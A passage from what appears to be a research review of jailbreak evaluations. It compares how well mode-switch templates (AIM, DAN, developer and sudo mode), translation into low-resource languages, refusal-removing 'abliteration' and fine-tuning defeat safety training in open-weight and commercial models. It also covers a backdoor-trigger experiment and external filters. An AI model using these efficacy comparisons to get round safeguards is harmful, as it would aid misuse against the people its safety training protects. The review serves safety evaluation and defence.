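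Differences between developers may explain the apparent contradiction with Wang and colleagues. All three of the larger models that Yi and colleagues tested are Llama models or descend from one, while the weakest small models, such as TinyLlama, come from groups that put little effort into safety training. With only 16 models, the effect of size is hard to separate from that of the developer. Yi and colleagues conclude that size is not the main factor, noting that TinyLlama answered far more plain harmful questions than Llama 3.2 and MiniCPM models of about the same size. DeepInception also succeeded less often on the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama (40%) than on a three-billion-parameter Qwen model (76%), even though the Qwen model had refused plain questions much more reliably.

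### Release date

The success rates of old templates might fall with each model release, because the templates have had longer to enter the training data of newer models. Chu and colleagues found such a fall for Llama, from 13–20% on Llama 2 to almost zero on Llama 3 and 3.1. Wang and colleagues tested several generations of models from other developers, and their results vary. The table compares models of similar size within each series.

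| Model | Release | Parameters | Plain questions | With in-the-wild templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | March 2024 | 2B | 14.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemma 2 | July 2024 | 2B | 11.4% | 37.7% |
| Phi-3 mini, short context | April 2024 | 3.8B | 14.3% | 15.7% |
| Phi-4 mini | March 2025 | 3.8B | 14.3% | 3.4% |
| Qwen1.5 | February 2024 | 1.8B | 52.9% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2 | June 2024 | 1.5B | 10.0% | 18.0% |
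| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 1.7B | 24.3% | 36.0% |
| SmolLM | July 2024 | 1.7B | 71.4% | 71.7% |
| SmolLM2 | February 2025 | 1.7B | 44.3% | 42.0% |

The templates' success rate on Google's Gemma rose from 1.1% to 37.7% in four months, even though the newer model refused plain questions slightly more often. Phi and SmolLM became harder to jailbreak, while Qwen became harder and then easier. Newer small models therefore don't necessarily resist old prompts. DeepSeek-V3, the most recent model in Chu and colleagues' test, was also the most vulnerable on average.

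### Safety training

The evidence is strongest for the effect of developers' training choices, because some pairs of models differ in little else. MiniCPM, from Tsinghua University, comes in two versions with the same size and initial fine-tuning. The developers trained one of them further with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. In tests by Wang and colleagues, this version answered 45.7% of plain questions, compared with 18.6% for the other, and 54.3% of questions inside templates, compared with 36.0%. The researchers think the added examples rewarded helpfulness but included too few cases in which the better answer was a refusal.

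Extra training can also lower attack success rates. Wang and colleagues compared three 1.5-billion-parameter models from the same teacher model. The average success rate across the plain questions and the 11 attacks was 28.9% for the DeepSeek-R1 model, and 6.7% and 1.6% for two models whose training data included explicit reasoning about safety. In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B to refuse automatically generated attack prompts. The resulting model answered 5.2% of standard requests placed inside the in-the-wild templates, compared with 83.4% for Zephyr 7B, which also derives from Mistral 7B but lacks this training.

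These pairs rule out size as an explanation, but most other comparisons between developers do not isolate the effect of safety training as well, because companies rarely publish their training data and their models differ in many ways at once. Wang and colleagues therefore describe their analysis of causes as largely observational. Training against one kind of attack may also not protect a model against others. When they applied the HarmBench method to three vulnerable small models, the average success rate fell from 58% to 10%, but an attack that escalates gradually over several messages worked about as well as before.

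### Filters outside the model

An operator can also protect a weak open-weight model with a separate filter. Chu and colleagues tried eight defences on nine models and found that Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta, reduced the average success rate from 62% to zero for AIM and from 43% to zero for each developer-mode prompt. They attribute this to the prompts' fixed wording, which looks unlike an ordinary message. An attack in which a second model rewrites each request still succeeded 59% of the time. Adding a safety reminder to the prompt cut the developer-mode rates only to 38% and 39%.

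Filters also worked on the smaller models. In tests by Yi and colleagues, a classifier from Meta's Llama Guard series cut DeepInception's success rate on four models from 30–76% to 0–2%. Wang and colleagues used a one-billion-parameter version, which is better suited to phones, and it roughly halved the success rate of most attacks.

These results matter for a company that builds a product on an open-weight model, since it can run a filter that its users can't remove. The filter gives no protection against people who download the model themselves, because they can leave it out.

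## Fine-tuned derivatives of open-weight models

Many people who run an open-weight model use a derivative, which is a released model that someone has trained further or altered. Jailbreak success rates measured on the parent model don't apply to its derivatives. Some derivatives lose part of the parent's resistance by accident, for example because their makers only wanted better code. Some makers remove refusals on purpose and release the result as "uncensored", while others add safety training, which can make the derivative harder to jailbreak than its parent.

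None of the studies below measured mode-switch prompts separately on a parent and its derivative. They used plain harmful requests, automated attacks and, in one case, a mixture of DAN templates.

### Why further training can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning starts from the parent's parameters, θ, and looks for a change, Δθ, that makes the answers in a new set of examples more probable. It minimises

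the sum over all examples of −log *p*(answer | prompt; θ + Δθ)

This formula has no term for the parent's refusals, so if the new examples contain no refusals, nothing rewards the model for continuing to refuse. The same parameters produce all of the model's behaviour, so a change that improves its code may alter its response to a request for malware. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) suggests two explanations for the loss of safety. The model may forget its safety training, or examples that always reward a helpful answer may work against that training.

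The choice of fine-tuning data matters even when all of it is harmless. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that models became much easier to jailbreak when this data resembled the data from their safety training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned versions of two models and found that harmfulness scores differed even between versions whose training differed only in the random seed. A safety figure for one derivative may therefore not apply even to another made in the same way.

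### Harmless training data in 2023

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat and the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 on ordinary instruction-and-answer datasets. Before and after fine-tuning, they sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories, with no jailbreak prompt. GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that got a 5.

| Training data | GPT-3.5, before | GPT-3.5, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
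|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | not tested | 0.0% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning used only one pass through each dataset. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama 2 complied with about 53 harmful requests, up from one, a far larger increase than chance would produce. Adding examples of refusals to the Alpaca data reduced the damage to GPT-3.5 but did not prevent it. With 250, 500 and 1,000 such examples, its harmful response rates were 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%, compared with 5.5% before fine-tuning.

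Qi and colleagues also tested a persona instruction that told the model to obey the user completely. Neither original model gave any responses with the top harm rating. After further training to adopt the persona, the rate reached 87.3% on GPT-3.5 and 72.1% on Llama 2. Further training can thus make a failed persona prompt work, but this training targeted that specific persona, so the result doesn't show that harmless data would make an old forum template work again. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) also found that models can be trained to be more susceptible to jailbreaks.

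Qi and colleagues also showed that testing a model with plain requests can miss deliberate changes to it. They trained a version of GPT-3.5 to answer harmful requests when the message contained a secret trigger, which gave it something like the hidden mode that writers of mode-switch prompts only claim exists. This version gave answers with the highest harmfulness rating to 4.2% of plain requests, close to the original model's 1.8%, but to 63.3% of requests with the trigger.

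### Parents and derivatives under an automated attack

In *Fine-Tuning, Quantization, and LLMs*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024) compared 11 fine-tuned models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face with six models that they treated as the parents. They had another language model, GPT-4o, repeatedly rewrite each of 50 AdvBench requests in response to the target's answers, rather than using a mode-switch prompt. GPT-4o also judged the results.

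The attack succeeded on 62% of requests for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 64% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Five of the six derivatives of these two models reached 100%, including LongWriter, a model for writing long texts. The sixth, which writes database queries, reached 68%. That is only three more successful requests than for its parent, Llama 3, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models were consistently more vulnerable than their parents, but some of their comparisons can't show this. The attack already succeeded on every request for Qwen2 and Mistral, so their derivatives could not be measured as more vulnerable. They compare Code Llama (60% attack success) with Llama 2 Chat (48%), but list Code Llama's parent as Llama 2 without the chat training, so it may never have had the chat model's refusals. Three of the 11 derivatives also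 belong to the Dolphin family, whose makers remove refusals on purpose.

The study's tables give no baseline rates, so they don't show whether the derivatives would have answered the plain requests anyway.

### Compression

Quantization makes a model smaller by storing each parameter with fewer bits, for example four instead of 16. This lets people run larger models on ordinary computers, but it changes the parameters slightly. Kumar and colleagues ran the same automated attack on compressed versions of three Llama models.

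| Model | Original | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 64% | 38% | 42% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 62% | 44% | 50% | 96% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 48% | 60% | 50% | 90% |

Two-bit compression made all three models much easier to jailbreak. Kumar and colleagues suggest that milder compression might improve resistance. The results for Llama 3.1 support this, but the 8-bit version of Llama 2 was less resistant than the original. They ran each test three times, yet every rate they publish is a multiple of 2%, so each seems to be a single count out of 50 rather than an average. Differences of about ten points could therefore be due to chance.

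*Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3-4B complied with 35.92% of 426 harmful requests at full precision and 44.13% after 4-bit compression, a difference of 35 requests. The requests were plain, with no jailbreak template, so the result shows that the compressed model refused less often but not whether an old template would work better on it.

### Derivatives on Hugging Face

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, audited public derivatives with a wider set of tests. Their safety score runs from 0 to 100, where higher is safer, and averages results on five sets of prompts that include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A separate score measures how often a model accepts harmless requests. The table shows how 11 small derivatives differed from their parents, in points. A negative number means the derivative did worse.

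| Derivative | Purpose or training data | Safety | Accepting harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Parent: Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct* | | | |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Following instructions | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| APIGen-FC | Calling software functions | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Abliterated | Removing refusals | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| CyberXP Agent | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +10.3 |
| code-instruct | Writing code | −3.1 | +12.6 |
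| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Content-safety data | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| *Parent: Qwen3-1.7B* | | | |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Calling software functions | +18.5 | −29.7 |
| DynaGuard | Enforcing safety rules | +0.5 | −23.0 |
| hh_harmful | Harmful data | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| Sushi-Coder | Writing code | −13.5 | −9.0 |

Eight of the 11 derivatives scored lower on safety than their parent models, but their stated purposes poorly predicted how much the scores changed. A model trained on content-safety data lost 14.2 points, while one whose maker had tried to remove its refusals lost only 1.9. The largest improvement, 18.5 points, was in a Qwen derivative that also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests. This model may refuse more requests of every kind, which would also lower the success rate of a jailbreak template.

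Small differences in these scores mean little because the three language models that judged each response all agreed on only 22.4% of about 276,000 responses. The majority verdict decided the rest. All the tested models also ran with a system prompt that told them to refuse unsafe requests, which people who download a model may not use. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented derivatives and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so their average isn't an estimate for Hugging Face as a whole.

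To find a quicker way to spot lost safety, the same study also compared the internal pattern associated with refusal in each derivative with that in its parent, but the size of the shift only weakly predicted the overall loss in test scores. A correction derived once from the parent worked better. It raised the average safety score of the Llama derivatives, which included the raw model from which Meta made the parent, by 8.5 points, to slightly above the parent's. On derivatives of a much larger Qwen model, however, it raised the safety score by 5.6 points but lowered the score for accepting harmless requests by 7.6 points.

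The effect of further training also depends on the parent model. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) tested methods that train only a small number of parameters and found that safety did not change in a consistent direction across all its fine-tuned models. Google's Gemma became less safe in all of the study's 11 categories, while Llama changed least. These are changes in safety scores, not success rates for mode-switch prompts.

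### DAN templates on Llama 3.1 derivatives

*Tulu 3* (2024) contains the test closest to a mode-switch test. It combines harmful requests from HarmBench with templates from Shen and colleagues' collection, which includes developer-mode prompts as well as DAN variants. It then samples 300 of the resulting prompts and reports the share that each model resisted. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses the same benchmark and describes this score as the inverse of the attack success rate, so the table subtracts each score from 100%.

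| Model | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 55.0% | 20.0% |
| Tülu 3, after first training stage | 11.7% | 6.3% |
| Tülu 3, after second stage | 30.3% | 31.0% |
| Tülu 3, final | 38.0% | 32.3% |
| Nemotron | not tested | 63.7% |
| Hermes 3 | not tested | 73.3% |

The 55.0% for the smaller Llama 3.1 model is surprising, because Chu and colleagues got no answers from that model with AIM or either developer-mode prompt. The wider collection probably contains templates that the model hadn't learned to refuse, though the judges and questions also differed. Llama 3.1's near-perfect resistance to three famous prompts therefore doesn't extend to forum templates in general.

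The 70-billion-parameter versions of Nemotron and Hermes 3 both build on Llama 3.1, and the templates worked on them more than three times as often as on Llama 3.1 Instruct. Further training didn't necessarily remove refusals, because developers can start from either the instruct version, which already has safety training, or the base model, which refuses few requests to begin with.

The three stages of Tülu 3 are a cleaner comparison, because each version is trained from the previous one. On the smaller model, the templates' success rate rose from 11.7% after the first stage to 38.0% after the third. Zhang and colleagues found that refusals of plain harmful requests hardly fell over the same stages. Later training can therefore make old templates work much better with little change in results on plain requests.

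This is the best evidence that an old mode-switch prompt may work again on a derivative, but the benchmark reports one combined figure for all its templates. To measure the effect on mode-switch prompts, a researcher would have to test a parent model and its derivative on the same questions, with and without the same developer-mode template.

### Derivatives with better resistance

Extra safety training can instead make a derivative safer. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) fine-tuned Tulu2-7B, an earlier model in the Tülu series, on safety examples built from jailbreaks that users had tried. Training on the full mixture of examples improved safety on both plain harmful requests and those that use jailbreak tactics. The paper doesn't give a separate result for mode claims. Mazeika and colleagues trained a version of Mistral 7B against automated attacks, and it resisted in-the-wild jailbreak templates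 far better than another derivative without that training.

A system prompt can also raise a model's safety score. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) gives a HarmBench pass rate of 95.00% for Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a model for security work, compared with 62.75% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The developers say they gave the model no dedicated safety training, and they tested it with its default system prompt. A related reasoning model reached 93.00% with a system prompt adapted from that one, so the prompt may account for much of the advantage. These rates are consistent with 400 requests and one response to each, which suggests that the developers sent the requests without jailbreak prompts.

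### Uncensored releases

Some makers try to remove refusals, either by training the model on examples in which it always complies or by altering its parameters directly, a method enthusiasts call "abliteration". 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies. 10a Labs found them mainly through keyword searches and used GPT-5 to classify the results, so it will have missed models that aren't labelled as uncensored.

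Production has accelerated since late 2025, when a tool appeared that automates the process. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month before then and about 338 a month afterwards. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

There are fewer measurements of how often these models comply. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models on plain unsafe requests and found that the effect of the modification didn't depend on model size. Some models with 14 billion parameters complied at least as often as models with 70 billion. Venice.ai, which commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model, claims a refusal rate of 2.2%, according to 10a Labs.

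A derivative fine-tuned to remove refusals needs no mode-switch prompt, because it has few refusals left to overcome. Its success rate may be close to 100% with or without a developer-mode template, and the template can make the answers worse, as Souly and colleagues found with a Dolphin model. A forum post claiming that a developer-mode prompt "still works" on a local model is therefore weak evidence unless the poster names the exact derivative and reports how it answered without the prompt.

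## Low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. In 2023, researchers found that GPT-4 answered harmful questions far more often in some of these languages than in English. This finding does not show that old jailbreak prompts still work in those languages, though people often cite it as if it did.

The claim confuses two experiments. In one, researchers translate a harmful question and send it without a jailbreak prompt to see whether a model refuses less often in Zulu than in English. In the other, they put the translated question inside a jailbreak template. Only the second is direct evidence about mode-switch prompts.

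Researchers also group languages differently. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classifies a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, and high-resource if it makes up more than 1%. By that rule, Bengali is low-resource and Arabic is medium-resource. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) puts Bengali in the middle group and Arabic in the high one. A success rate for "low-resource languages" therefore depends partly on which languages the researchers count as low-resource.

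### Translated questions on GPT-4

Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the 520 AdvBench requests into 12 languages, four from each resource group. They sent each translation to the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 at temperature 0, translated the responses back into English and labelled them by hand. They labelled a response "unclear" if it was nonsensical, or if it neither refused nor gave harmful information. For comparison, they put the English requests into several jailbreak prompts, including the AIM persona template.

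| Request | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Mid-resource languages, average of four | 8.3% | 88.7% | 3.1% |
| High-resource languages, average of four | 3.4% | 95.2% | 1.4% |
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| English, inside AIM | 55.8% | 43.6% | 0.6% |

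The paper's best-known figure, 79%, which is not in this table, counts a request as a success if GPT-4 answered it in at least one of the four low-resource languages. The same calculation gives 21.9% for the mid-resource group and 11.0% for the high-resource group. Yong and colleagues conclude that translation matches or surpasses the best jailbreaks, but they tried each request only once with AIM and four times with translation. With one try per request, AIM succeeded on 290 of the 520 requests and Zulu on 276, a difference that could easily be chance.

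Yong and colleagues noticed that AIM's answers were also more detailed and used more sophisticated terms than the translated answers. They suspect this is because GPT-4 writes better in English.

The experiment shows that GPT-4's refusals in 2023 depended heavily on the language of the prompt. It doesn't show whether a template would have worked better in Zulu than in English, because Yong and colleagues never tested a template in Zulu.

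### Zulu on other models

Chu and colleagues included translation into Zulu among the methods in JailbreakRadar. The table lists it alongside plain English questions and the English developer-mode template Dev Mode v2.

| Model | Plain English | Zulu | Dev Mode v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
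| ChatGLM3 6B | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

Translating harmful questions into Zulu made an answer more likely only on the two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The other six models were less likely to answer a question in Zulu than the same question in English. Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to capability, since the OpenAI models could process Zulu well enough to answer harmful questions in it and the others mostly could not. Their judge did not count a response as a success if it only translated or rephrased the question, so these responses should not have inflated the Zulu rates.

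Vicuna was far more vulnerable to the developer-mode template than to prompts in Zulu, while GPT-4 was more vulnerable to the Zulu prompts. A model's vulnerability to one method is therefore a poor predictor of its vulnerability to the other.

The filter Prompt-Guard stopped every developer-mode attempt but cut Zulu's average success rate across the eight models only from 0.28 to 0.27. A filter that blocks high-perplexity text, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability, cut Zulu's rate to 0.04 but left the developer-mode rates unchanged. The second filter would probably also block harmless questions in Zulu, since it responds to the unfamiliar language and not to harm.

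### A translated question inside AIM

Deng and colleagues used the same 315 harmful English questions in both experiments, 15 from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 300 from Anthropic's red-teaming data, and had native speakers translate them into nine languages. They sent each question alone and then inside AIM, which they chose because it had the most votes on Jailbreak Chat in September 2023. AIM stayed in English while the question was in the other language.

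The researchers tested the June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at temperature 0. They translated the responses into English with Google Translate, and GPT-4 judged them. In a pilot, GPT-4's verdicts had agreed closely with human labels. The table shows the share of questions that received an unsafe response. The researchers classify Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese as high-resource languages, Arabic, Korean and Thai as medium-resource, and the last three in the table as low-resource.

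| Language | GPT-3.5, question alone | GPT-3.5, with AIM | GPT-4, question alone | GPT-4, with AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 72.1% | 1.0% | 28.3% |
| Chinese | 2.2% | 81.3% | 3.5% | 41.9% |
| Italian | 2.9% | 83.2% | 2.5% | 44.4% |
| Vietnamese | 7.9% | 81.3% | 4.8% | 34.3% |
| Arabic | 6.0% | 82.5% | 3.5% | 29.8% |
| Korean | 9.8% | 80.0% | 3.8% | 34.9% |
| Thai | 18.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 46.7% |
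| Bengali | 28.3% | 83.2% | 12.7% | 38.4% |
| Swahili | 7.9% | 83.5% | 6.3% | 43.5% |
| Javanese | 8.6% | 71.4% | 11.4% | 52.4% |

Without AIM, both models gave unsafe responses about three times as often to questions in low-resource languages as to those in high-resource languages. But the rates varied a lot between individual languages, even within a group. GPT-3.5 was more than three times as likely to give an unsafe response in Bengali as in Swahili, and more likely to give one in Thai, a medium-resource language, than in Swahili or Javanese.

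With the AIM template, the difference between high- and low-resource languages almost disappears. On GPT-3.5, high-resource languages averaged 81.9% and low-resource languages 79.4%. Deng and colleagues suggest that the template influences the model's response so strongly that the language of the question matters little.

On GPT-4, AIM worked better with translated questions (40.7% on average) than with English ones (28.3%). But high-resource Italian did about as well as low-resource Swahili, and Arabic hardly better than English. Javanese had the highest rate, so low-resource status may add something, but most of the gain came from using a language other than English.

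An attacker who tried all nine languages with AIM would have succeeded on 79.0% of the questions on GPT-4. The three high-resource languages alone would have given 60.0%, and the three low-resource ones 68.6%. Without AIM, the figures were 5.7% for the high-resource languages and 22.9% for the low-resource ones, so using a low-resource language mattered much more for a plain question than for one inside the template.

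Deng and colleagues measured a 28.3% success rate for AIM with English requests on the June snapshot of GPT-4, while Yong and colleagues measured 55.8%. Comparing a Zulu rate from one study with a Swahili rate from another is therefore unreliable, even for the same model.

Deng and colleagues also translated AIM itself, so that the whole message was in the target language. GPT-3.5's average rate fell from 80.9% to 58.7%, with the largest drops in the low-resource languages. They think the model no longer fully understood the instructions. Translating a developer-mode prompt, which is usually longer than AIM, into a low-resource language would probably weaken it too.

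### Developer mode and sudo mode across languages

*A Cross-Language Investigation into Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test of mode claims across languages. The researchers used English and eight other languages, of which only Swahili is low-resource by the Common Crawl rule. They call Chinese low-resource, evidently by mistake, since they later treat Swahili that way. They avoided other rare languages because they doubted that machine translation would be accurate enough.

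The researchers started with 745 harmful questions and kept 365 that translated well. They sent each question in every language, alone and inside each of seven templates. All seven use role play. One also asks the model to simulate a developer mode, and another refers to a sudo mode. The researchers tested the November 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and four versions of Vicuna.

For each template, Li and colleagues report how much it reduced the number of safe responses, which include refusals and harmless answers:

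relative drop = 1 − (safe responses with the template ÷ safe responses without it)

A value of 100% means the template eliminated safe responses, and a negative value means it increased their number. The last column shows results for a persona template that asks the model to act as if it had been jailbroken.

| Model | Developer mode | Sudo mode | Simulated jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | −1.6% | 66.7% | 99.8% |
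| GPT-4, November 2023 | 2.3% | 15.1% | 5.2% |
| Vicuna 1.3, 7B | 98.7% | 35.1% | 99.7% |
| Vicuna 1.3, 13B | 95.0% | −31.0% | 99.5% |
| Vicuna 1.5, 7B | 95.9% | 75.7% | 98.5% |
| Vicuna 1.5, 13B | 98.9% | 96.0% | 99.9% |

The developer-mode template made almost no difference on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 but removed nearly all of Vicuna's safe responses. This fits the earlier tests of the same OpenAI snapshots and of Vicuna. Translating the question evidently did not restore the template's effect on the OpenAI models.

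The sudo template did better on GPT-3.5, where it cut safe responses by two-thirds. That is a surprisingly large effect for a snapshot that resisted most old templates, and the simulated jailbreak had an even larger one. But the drop is not a success rate, because Li and colleagues labeled irrelevant responses "non-compliant" rather than safe. A template can therefore reduce safe responses by confusing the model as well as by getting harmful answers.

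These figures combine the languages. Li and colleagues say the templates tended to succeed more often in lower-resource languages, but the differences were not pronounced, which agrees with the AIM results. Without a template, attacks on GPT-4 had a relatively high success rate only in Swahili.

### Results since 2025

The models in these experiments are all from 2023. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven newer commercial models in Afrikaans, Xhosa, Zulu and Swahili: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-3-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used machine translations of questions from Deng and colleagues' set, with no jailbreak template, and labelled the responses by hand.

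In single messages, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful responses more than 10% of the time, with rates of 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. These rates imply eight and six harmful responses to about 46 questions in each language, and the 95% interval for isiZulu is 9% to 31%. English had the lowest rate on every model. Across all models, harmful response rates did not differ significantly between languages (*p* = 0.089), but with so few questions the test could have missed a modest effect.

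Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation alone has become mostly ineffective. They contrast their results with a rate of 83.49% for Kiswahili on GPT-3.5 in 2023, but that rate was measured with the AIM template. Deng and colleagues measured 7.94% for Kiswahili questions without a template, so the low rates on newer models are not evidence of a large improvement in that language.

The evidence that success rates have fallen is better for Zulu. GPT-4 answered 53.1% of the Zulu requests in 2023, while both GPT-4o models stayed below 10%. The questions differed, and Marx and Dunaiski kept only the ones that translated best, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. These results suggest that translating requests into Zulu no longer reliably jailbreaks OpenAI's models.

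*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports similar figures for GPT-4o on plain HarmBench requests. The share of unsafe responses was 4.0% in English and Telugu and 5.5% in Swahili. Across the ten languages, it ranged from 3.0% in German to 8.0% in Bengali. Both jailbreak methods in the study raised the rates for most models and languages, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most resistant.

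Marx and Dunaiski also translated 55 conversations from a collection in which people had jailbroken a model over several messages. Success rates were much higher than for single messages.

| Language | Lowest rate among the seven models | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% | 83.6% |
| Afrikaans | 60.0% | 78.2% |
| Kiswahili | 41.8% | 70.9% |
| isiXhosa | 21.8% | 58.2% |
| isiZulu | 21.8% | 58.2% |

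English had the highest maximum rate, so high rates are not specific to low-resource languages. The collection contains only conversations that had already succeeded, which makes high rates in English more likely. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the lowest rates in English, Afrikaans and Kiswahili.

*IndicJR* (2026) also reported high jailbreak success rates in South Asian languages. Attacks on open-weight models succeeded at close to the maximum rate in most of the languages. Attacks on models behind vendors' interfaces succeeded less often, but their success rates still often exceeded 0.5. English attack prompts transferred at average rates from about 0.59 for Nepali and Odia to about 0.70 for Urdu and Hindi. As with AIM, the attacks worked across all the languages, with small differences between them. The benchmark covers two families of attack, so these rates don't show how well mode-switch prompts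 work on their own.

### Little safety training in the language

The most common explanation for these differences is that developers teach refusal mainly in English, while models learn other languages from web text. A model can therefore understand a harmful question in Zulu without having learned to refuse it. Wei and colleagues use the term "mismatched generalization" for cases like this, where a model's abilities extend to an area its safety training does not cover. GPT-4's results in Zulu fit this explanation well, because the model answered more than half of the requests and refused only about one in six.

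Deng and colleagues tested this by adding the missing training. They wrote 50 English question-and-answer pairs, 15 of them about unsafe requests, and had GPT-3.5 translate them into the nine other languages. After fine-tuning on the resulting 500 pairs, GPT-3.5's average rate of unsafe responses to translated questions fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. With the AIM template, it fell from 80.9% to 60.0%. AIM's continued success is unsurprising, since it had also worked on 72.1% of the English questions.

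SeaLLM, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, gave unsafe responses to 2.9% of the questions in Vietnamese, 4.4% in Thai and 6.0% in Javanese, all languages its developers had included in its training. The rates were 30.5% in Swahili and 26.0% in Bengali, which they had not targeted.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of Vicuna 7B on refusals in nine languages. The average success rate of attacks without a template fell from 61% to 2%. But the 100 training questions came from the same 365 used in the test, so part of the improvement may come from questions the model had already seen.

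More safety training can make a model less useful. When Deng and colleagues increased the share of unsafe examples in the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100%, average accuracy on two ordinary multilingual tests fell from 46.7% to 35.3%. They think this happened because the refusals in the data were too short and uniform.

### Poor comprehension

A model that barely understands a language often gives useless responses, which a strict judge does not count as successful attacks, so the model looks safe. In Deng and colleagues' tests, Vicuna 7B gave unsafe responses to 57% of the questions in English but only 23% in Bengali. The Bengali rate was lower because 75% of the responses were irrelevant or unnatural, not because the model had learned to refuse, and only 2% were safe. If a later version understood Bengali better but had no better safety training, attacks in Bengali would probably succeed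 more often.

GPT-4's results in Hmong and Scots Gaelic show the same problem. To separate comprehension from refusal, let *u* be the share of unclear responses and *a* the share of the remaining responses that answer the request:

success rate = (1 − *u*) × *a*

For Scots Gaelic, *u* is 0.117 and *a* is 0.488, which gives a success rate of 43%. For Hmong, *u* is 0.665 and *a* is 0.862, which gives 29%. Although the success rate was lower in Hmong, GPT-4 complied in 86% of its clear responses, compared with 49% in Scots Gaelic. The success rate measures the risk on that version of the model, while *a* better indicates how little the safety training covered the language.

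A lenient judge makes the opposite mistake, counting useless responses as successes. For *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues translated 50 AdvBench requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani and sent them to Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B. They counted a request as a success if the judge accepted a response in any of the four languages. The table compares three judges: a keyword rule, a fine-tuned classifier and a larger Qwen3 model that scored the responses with the StrongREJECT criteria.

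| Judge | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 | All three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 92% | 100% | 96% | 96.0% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 50% | 80% | 58% | 62.7% |
| StrongREJECT criteria | 2% | 6% | 0% | 2.7% |

Translation was the most effective of the eight attacks in the study when responses were scored by the keyword rule, but the least effective when they were scored by the StrongREJECT criteria. Nguyen and colleagues then read 50 of Vicuna's responses and found that in 31 of them the model had only translated the request back into English. The keyword rule counts such a response as a jailbreak.

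The 2.7% may be slightly wrong because the model that applied the StrongREJECT criteria is not the one Souly and colleagues validated. But the manual check and Chu and colleagues' Zulu rates of 4% to 21% on small models both support the low figure. Translation also seems to have made Vicuna less dangerous. By the same criteria, it answered 24% of the plain English requests and only 6% of the translated ones, even with four languages to choose from.

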